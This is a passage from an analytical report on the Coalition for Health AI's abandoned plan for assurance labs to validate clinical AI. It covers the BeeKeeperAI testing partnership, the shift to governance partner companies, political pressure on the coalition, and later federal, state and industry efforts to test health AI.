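A hospital's size mattered less than whether it belonged to a hospital system. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% had checked accuracy, compared with 74% of those with more than 400. A small hospital in a large system can probably use the system's analysts, while an independent one has to hire its own. This is good evidence that shared expertise helps, but a parent organisation can supply that expertise as well as a national lab can.

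The survey did not measure how good the tests were. Califf, then FDA commissioner, insisted in late 2024 that hospitals must validate AI in the setting where they use it, but Axios also quoted him as saying that he did not know of "a single health system in the U.S." capable of doing so. If he was right, hospitals needed local validation that none of them could yet carry out, which makes an imperfect shared test look more attractive.

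### What CHAI's members had not settled

In March 2024, Anderson predicted that there would be about 30 labs within the year. In October, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the labs would work. They had not yet agreed on who the labs' customers would be, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*.

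The easiest case was a developer that wanted a test before applying to the FDA. Participants agreed that the developer would pay as the lab's customer. But the FDA already regulates those tools, and much of the argument for the labs concerned unregulated ones. Nobody knew whether Duke, Mayo or Stanford would send a lab the models they had built for their own patients.

Hospitals that wanted a product tested before buying it were the other obvious customers, but participants disagreed about who should pay. A vendor that paid might expect approval in return and would probably add the cost to its price. If hospitals paid, those with the smallest budgets would again struggle to get a good test. A doctor from a large academic centre suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share rising over time.

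The range of products made it harder for a lab to support itself. One participant compared the variety of health AI to the difference between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A lab that specialized in one kind of imaging software might not find enough customers to survive, but if it accepted every kind of product, it might not test any of them well.

To help rural hospitals, participants proposed that a group of wealthy health systems do the first round of testing and publish the results. This would address the cost, but large urban systems might have few patients like those in a rural clinic. It was unclear whether CHAI would charge for access to its registry, or who would keep checking models after small hospitals installed them. On conflicts of interest, a CHAI staff member pointed to manufacturing, where companies may test their own products if they make detailed disclosures.

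Participants also worried about intellectual property. A developer might have to give its model to a university hospital that was building a similar one, and a hospital might have to share valuable data or methods with a competitor's lab. This concern applied even if labs graded their rivals fairly. Fierce Healthcare later called intellectual property a particular problem for labs at academic medical centres, where CHAI had planned to put the first ones.

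### The BeeKeeperAI arrangement

CHAI certified its first testing partnership in May 2025. BeeKeeperAI, a software company, would provide a secure platform called EscrowAI. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta would provide patient data, starting with chronic heart failure. CHAI had stopped using the term "quality assurance lab" by then, but the partnership was the closest it came to opening one.

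CHAI's *BeeKeeperAI* describes how the platform of that name evaluates a model. The developer and the medical school first sign a document that describes the model, the data it needs and the required output, and discloses any conflicts of interest. The school then prepares the data and attests that they meet the specification. The developer sends its model into the school's computing environment, where it runs in a sealed area. The developer never sees the patient records, the school never sees the model's inner workings, and BeeKeeperAI takes possession of neither. The platform then produces a performance report and a permanent record of which version of the model ran on which data.

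This is a good answer to the intellectual property problem, but CHAI's answer on conflicts of interest is less complete. CHAI barred the schools from controlling the validation and from tying payment to a favourable result, and it could withdraw BeeKeeperAI's certification if the company failed to enforce the rules. But BeeKeeperAI disclosed that Mount Sinai's medical school is an investor, so the school benefits if developers like the service and has a mild incentive to keep them happy.

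Developers would pay for validation, but BeeKeeperAI gave no prices. Michael Blum, its chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* that validating a simple model might take a week or two and would be "not particularly expensive". A model that needed scans, genetic data and doctors' notes would cost more, he said.

The service did not include local validation, so hospitals had to arrange their own tests of how a model performed on their patients. The data came from two medical schools in New York and Atlanta, which makes Fierce Healthcare's description of it as nationally representative hard to accept. Anderson said CHAI was still looking for partners in the Southwest, the Mountain West and the Pacific Northwest.

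CHAI also let each developer decide whether and when to publish its results in the registry. Developers have reason to keep poor results private, so a hospital using the registry would see mostly successes. That would make it much less useful than the public registry proposed in the JAMA paper.

No model was being tested or waiting to be tested when the service opened. Blum said this was because many startups are less ready than they claim, while others have begun selling and fear that another validation could cause trouble. Neither CHAI nor BeeKeeperAI appears to have published any test results since. Developers decide whether to publish, so tests may have taken place, but without published results hospitals have no public evidence that the service can tell a good heart-failure model from a bad one.

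## Why the labs were dropped and what replaced them

Anderson later said that CHAI had given up on assurance labs months before BeeKeeperAI's service opened in May 2025, but made no announcement. The best-known attack on CHAI, an article O'Neill and Makary published in October 2025, came too late to have caused the decision.

### Missed deadlines and a quiet change of course

In March 2024 CHAI said it would help set up labs by the end of the summer, and Anderson told Reader that 30 health systems were preparing to open them. By August CHAI had announced none, and it told Fierce Healthcare that it would name the first two by the end of the year. Anderson was still giving that date in the autumn, but CHAI did not expect to finish its certification process until the end of April 2025, so any labs named by December could not have been certified under the finished process.

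*The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe*, the profile published around New Year, gave early 2025 as the next target. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare in February 2026 that the idea had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, which began on 20 January 2025, and that no single conversation had ended it.

Anderson played down the change in public. He told Fierce Healthcare in late May 2025 that the old name, "quality assurance lab", did not capture everything the new providers would offer. CHAI still wanted testing services across the country in partnership with about 30 health systems, the same number as before. On 3 June he told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead", in response to a STAT newsletter that had reported they were. He described the shift as a matter of "naming conventions". By February 2026 he was calling the labs a misstep.

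These statements are hard to reconcile. Mara Lederman, co-founder of the software company Signal1, supports the early date. Her company began its formal relationship with CHAI in February 2025, and she said it got involved only after the lab effort had ended. CHAI most likely stopped work on the original network early in the year but continued a smaller testing scheme into the summer. Even so, members who heard Anderson at Stanford would have gotten the wrong impression.

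### The two "labs" that CHAI certified

In October 2025, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, drawing on Politico, that CHAI had certified two assurance labs. These were almost certainly BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, which Gizmodo named as certified organisations that month. CHAI called them "assurance resource providers", its new name for partner companies that test AI models or help hospitals manage them.

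Only BeeKeeperAI, with its two medical schools, resembled the labs in the plan. Citadel AI sells software that hospitals, vendors and insurers can use to run their own tests, according to CHAI's *Citadel AI*. Duke, Stanford and Mayo were planned hosts for a lab network that never formed. Gizmodo also wrote that CHAI had laboratories there, but CHAI does not appear to have certified a lab at any of the three.

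### From labs to partner companies

CHAI announced four more providers in June 2025: Signal1, LensAI (since renamed Complira), ALIGNMT AI and Ferrum. They help hospitals with AI governance, which means tracking the AI tools in use and checking that they still work. Signal1 sells what Lederman calls an "AI management system", which can generate CHAI's model card among other reports.

A lab would have tested a product once for many possible buyers, whereas a governance company works for one hospital at a time, usually on products the hospital already has. Slides by CHAI's director of strategy and policy, Orr-Ewing (2025), list local validation and monitoring among these companies' services. The slides are dated January 2025 but must be later, since they describe events of that June. Local validation and monitoring cover what BeeKeeperAI left out, but each hospital still pays for its own checks.

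CHAI was still writing the governance rules while it recruited companies to follow them. Pacific AI said in 2025 that it would work with CHAI to establish the framework and then serve as a certified provider under it. A company that helps write the standard has an advantage over later applicants.

Certification continued after the officials' article. ModelOp (2025), which sells governance software, announced its own certification on 11 November. In February 2026, Signal1 told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked the companies to stop calling themselves certified, with immediate effect. Signal1 had signed its certification agreement only four months earlier. Anderson said that members wanted "a whole ecosystem of tools and frameworks", so CHAI had replaced the scheme with a broader Partner Program. That doesn't explain why the companies had to stop immediately. CHAI may have wanted to look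 less like a regulator, though nobody there has said so.

It is unclear what happened to the 32 or so organisations that had shown interest in becoming labs. When Fierce Healthcare asked Anderson whether he had told them that the labs had been dropped, he replied that many were now assurance resource providers and named six companies. ALIGNMT, one of the six, says it joined CHAI only in spring 2025. Even if all six had been candidates, about 26 would remain unaccounted for. Anderson also did not mention the hospitals, such as UMass Memorial, that CHAI had been preparing to certify.

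### Whether hospitals wanted something else

Anderson says CHAI changed its plan because it had misjudged demand. He told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had assumed doctors and nurses most wanted tests before purchase, but they wanted monitoring after deployment. In early 2025, he said, he talked to "one of the best resourced hospitals in the country", which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to add many more. At $2 million a year for five models, for example, oversight would cost $400,000 per model each year, about what Cohen's contacts said it costs to vet a complex new algorithm once.

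Other evidence supports him. Duke, one of the planned hosts, announced a platform in 2024 to help hospitals keep track of their AI and eventually monitor it, according to the profile. Its partner was Avanade, a joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture. That year, some CHAI members doubted that a one-time certification could protect patients, since models degrade and hospitals differ. Shah, the Stanford co-author of the JAMA proposal, already expected the labs to release parts of their work as software for use inside hospitals. Lederman said in September 2025 that procedures designed for a few pilots were failing as hospitals went from 50 AI tools to 100 or 300, though her company sells a solution to that problem.

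But the labs were supposed to help hospitals that could not test products themselves, and the one conversation Anderson described was with a rich hospital. Mello (2025), a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told a House committee that most healthcare organisations and health insurers do little vetting of AI tools before using them. They may see no need for it, or they may be unable to afford it. If cost is the obstacle, weak demand was a reason to find a subsidy for the labs. The JAMA plan had also included monitoring, so CHAI could have changed what the labs did without dropping them.

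### Political pressure before the article

Politics could have contributed to the labs' collapse, though O'Neill and Makary did not attack CHAI until about eight months afterward. Fox reported that in November 2024 four House Republicans asked HHS to "walk back support" for CHAI's lab model. The Biden officials who had promoted the labs left office in January 2025, around when Anderson says the idea failed. The profile had warned that the whole plan was under threat without Trump's support. The labs did not legally need HHS's backing, but a developer has more reason to pay for a voluntary test if regulators may one day consider the results.

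Anderson says CHAI has friendly relations with the new administration and met Trump's transition team days after the election, then several HHS agencies in the following months, all at the administration's request. He attended the White House launch of its AI Action Plan in July 2025 and said the October article "came out of left field". If he thought relations were good, he had little reason to drop the labs to please Trump's officials. But he also has an interest in presenting the change as a response to members rather than a retreat. Nobody has produced a document or witness tying the decision to political pressure. The case that such pressure caused it rests on timing, which fits Anderson's explanation equally well.

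### Poor execution

An executive who worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that its leaders had rushed into specific projects "instead of rallying a community around a shared north star" and had not communicated CHAI's direction clearly to members. The executive said CHAI had "thus far failed to deliver".

This is one unnamed person's judgement, but the public record supports much of it. Anderson was promising two labs by December 2024 while members were still debating who the customers would be. CHAI also took on much other work, including a project with the Vatican on a faith-based approach to AI and possible chapters in Spain and Singapore. Lederman was more forgiving, saying that people should think of CHAI as a startup and that startups often change their language every few months.

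Bad management explains the missed deadlines better than it explains the decision to drop the labs, since a late project can still go ahead. It may also explain why CHAI discovered the weak demand so late. If CHAI's leaders had settled who would pay before they promised 30 labs, they would probably have learned in early 2024 how few customers they had.

### What the article cost CHAI

On 10 October 2025, days after the article appeared, STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025) reported that Amazon had not renewed its membership and that Microsoft was reviewing its own. Neither company linked its decision to the administration. By February 2026 both had left, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had stepped down from the board. Fierce Healthcare attributes both companies' departures to the article. That is plausible for Microsoft, but Amazon may have decided before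 it appeared.

The officials had complained mainly about Big Tech, which lost its only vote on CHAI's board when Horvitz left. If CHAI's other 2024 directors were still in place and nobody had taken his seat, the big academic health systems then held four of six votes, which gave them more control than before.

Anderson said CHAI had lost no healthcare providers and had gained several, including the University of Texas and Emory. CHAI's figures make this hard to check. In March 2024 Anderson said more than 600 health systems had signed up, but Orr-Ewing's later slides list "200+". The earlier number may include organisations that had only expressed interest. The slides also list 75% of members as industry, far more than the one-third Pencina had described as commercial.

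CHAI uninvited journalists from its November 2025 meeting in San Diego, saying it wanted a smaller event. The anonymous executive thought the attack had done some good, because CHAI began to communicate better and focus on its members' needs. But the executive doubted that CHAI would regain the trust of those who had left.

CHAI (2026) reported in March that more than 1,000 people had taken part in its working groups. It also reported just over 220 downloads of the groups' publications so far in 2026, a small number even for ten weeks. In July CHAI launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026).

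### Federal policy since the labs

O'Neill and Makary have both left their posts. Reports of O'Neill's departure from HHS came in February 2026, and Makary resigned abruptly in mid-May, according to *FDA in Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. There is no sign that HHS has gone back to supporting the labs.

The government has also not found another way to test the tools that the FDA does not review. In autumn 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to evaluate the performance of medical AI. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal framework more than a year later. A mid-2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for the government to examine highly advanced AI models, sometimes before release, but Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* describes its purpose as assessing security risks, so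 it would not help a hospital determine whether a sepsis model works.

In late December 2025, HHS moved to scrap several Biden-era health technology policies, including HTI-1's model card rule, according to McGrath (2026) in *AI 411*. Without this disclosure requirement, developers have a reason to fill in CHAI's card only if their customers ask for it.

State laws have filled part of the gap. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, Tanner reports, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July. Trump has ordered that a national framework should override state AI laws, but Anderson told hospitals in November to expect a "patchwork" for the next year or two.

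### Who does parts of the job now

The closest successor to the labs is the AI Assessment Lab, which the American Heart Association is developing with Dandelion Health, a health data company. It is meant to validate predictive AI for heart disease and related conditions. In mid-2025 the association was still looking for beta customers. CHAI's members had worried about how one lab could test everything from billing software to scans, a problem this lab avoids by covering a narrow field. The association also doesn't run hospitals that build competing models, so Yoo's objection is weaker here.

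UMass Chan Medical School and MITRE set up a lab separately from CHAI, with $550,000 from Massachusetts, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan Medical School to Establish AI Assurance Lab* (2024). The article describes the lab as focused on whether a tool works in a particular hospital setting, a question CHAI's labs would largely have left to the hospital. The grant would cover vetting about one complex algorithm, according to estimates Cohen heard.

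MITRE also worked on a pilot with the National Institutes of Health. NIH (2026) recommended a collaborative AI Assurance Lab that would develop benchmarks, testing methods and guidance. The lab would serve biomedical researchers, so it would offer little direct help to a hospital choosing between two products.

Other schemes assess organisations. In June 2025 CHAI partnered with the Joint Commission, the country's largest healthcare accreditor, and they issued guidance on responsible AI later that year. According to HIT Consultant, they planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification open to more than 22,000 healthcare organisations. By February 2026 CHAI had released only a framework for the playbooks. The certification could show that a hospital has sensible procedures for choosing and monitoring AI, but even excellent procedures don't guarantee that the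 models it buys are good.

URAC's accreditation and a certification programme from the Consumer Technology Association have a similar limit. Both cover developers as well as healthcare providers, so they may help a buyer judge the company behind a product, but neither provides a published comparison of how individual models perform, as the labs were meant to. CHAI's Partner Program offers even less assurance. Its companies follow CHAI's frameworks and document what they can do, according to the head of Ferrum, one of the partners.

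Some states are trying sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies can use AI under relaxed rules. Utah is testing a system from the company Doctronic that helps renew existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request, but in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board still recommended suspending the programme pending further discussion. It argued that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals relatively low-risk, but he told Tanner that a patient's latest lab results might call for a change in the prescription.

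Unlike a lab working from old records, a sandbox can show what happens when patients and staff use a tool. But it covers one product in one state, and the result may not carry over to another. Anderson sees promise in the approach. In December, Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Anderson thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work. The labs were supposed to supply some of that proof.

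Regulators would still have to decide how well an algorithm must perform. Anderson asked at a November conference whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate before a state allows its use. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said.
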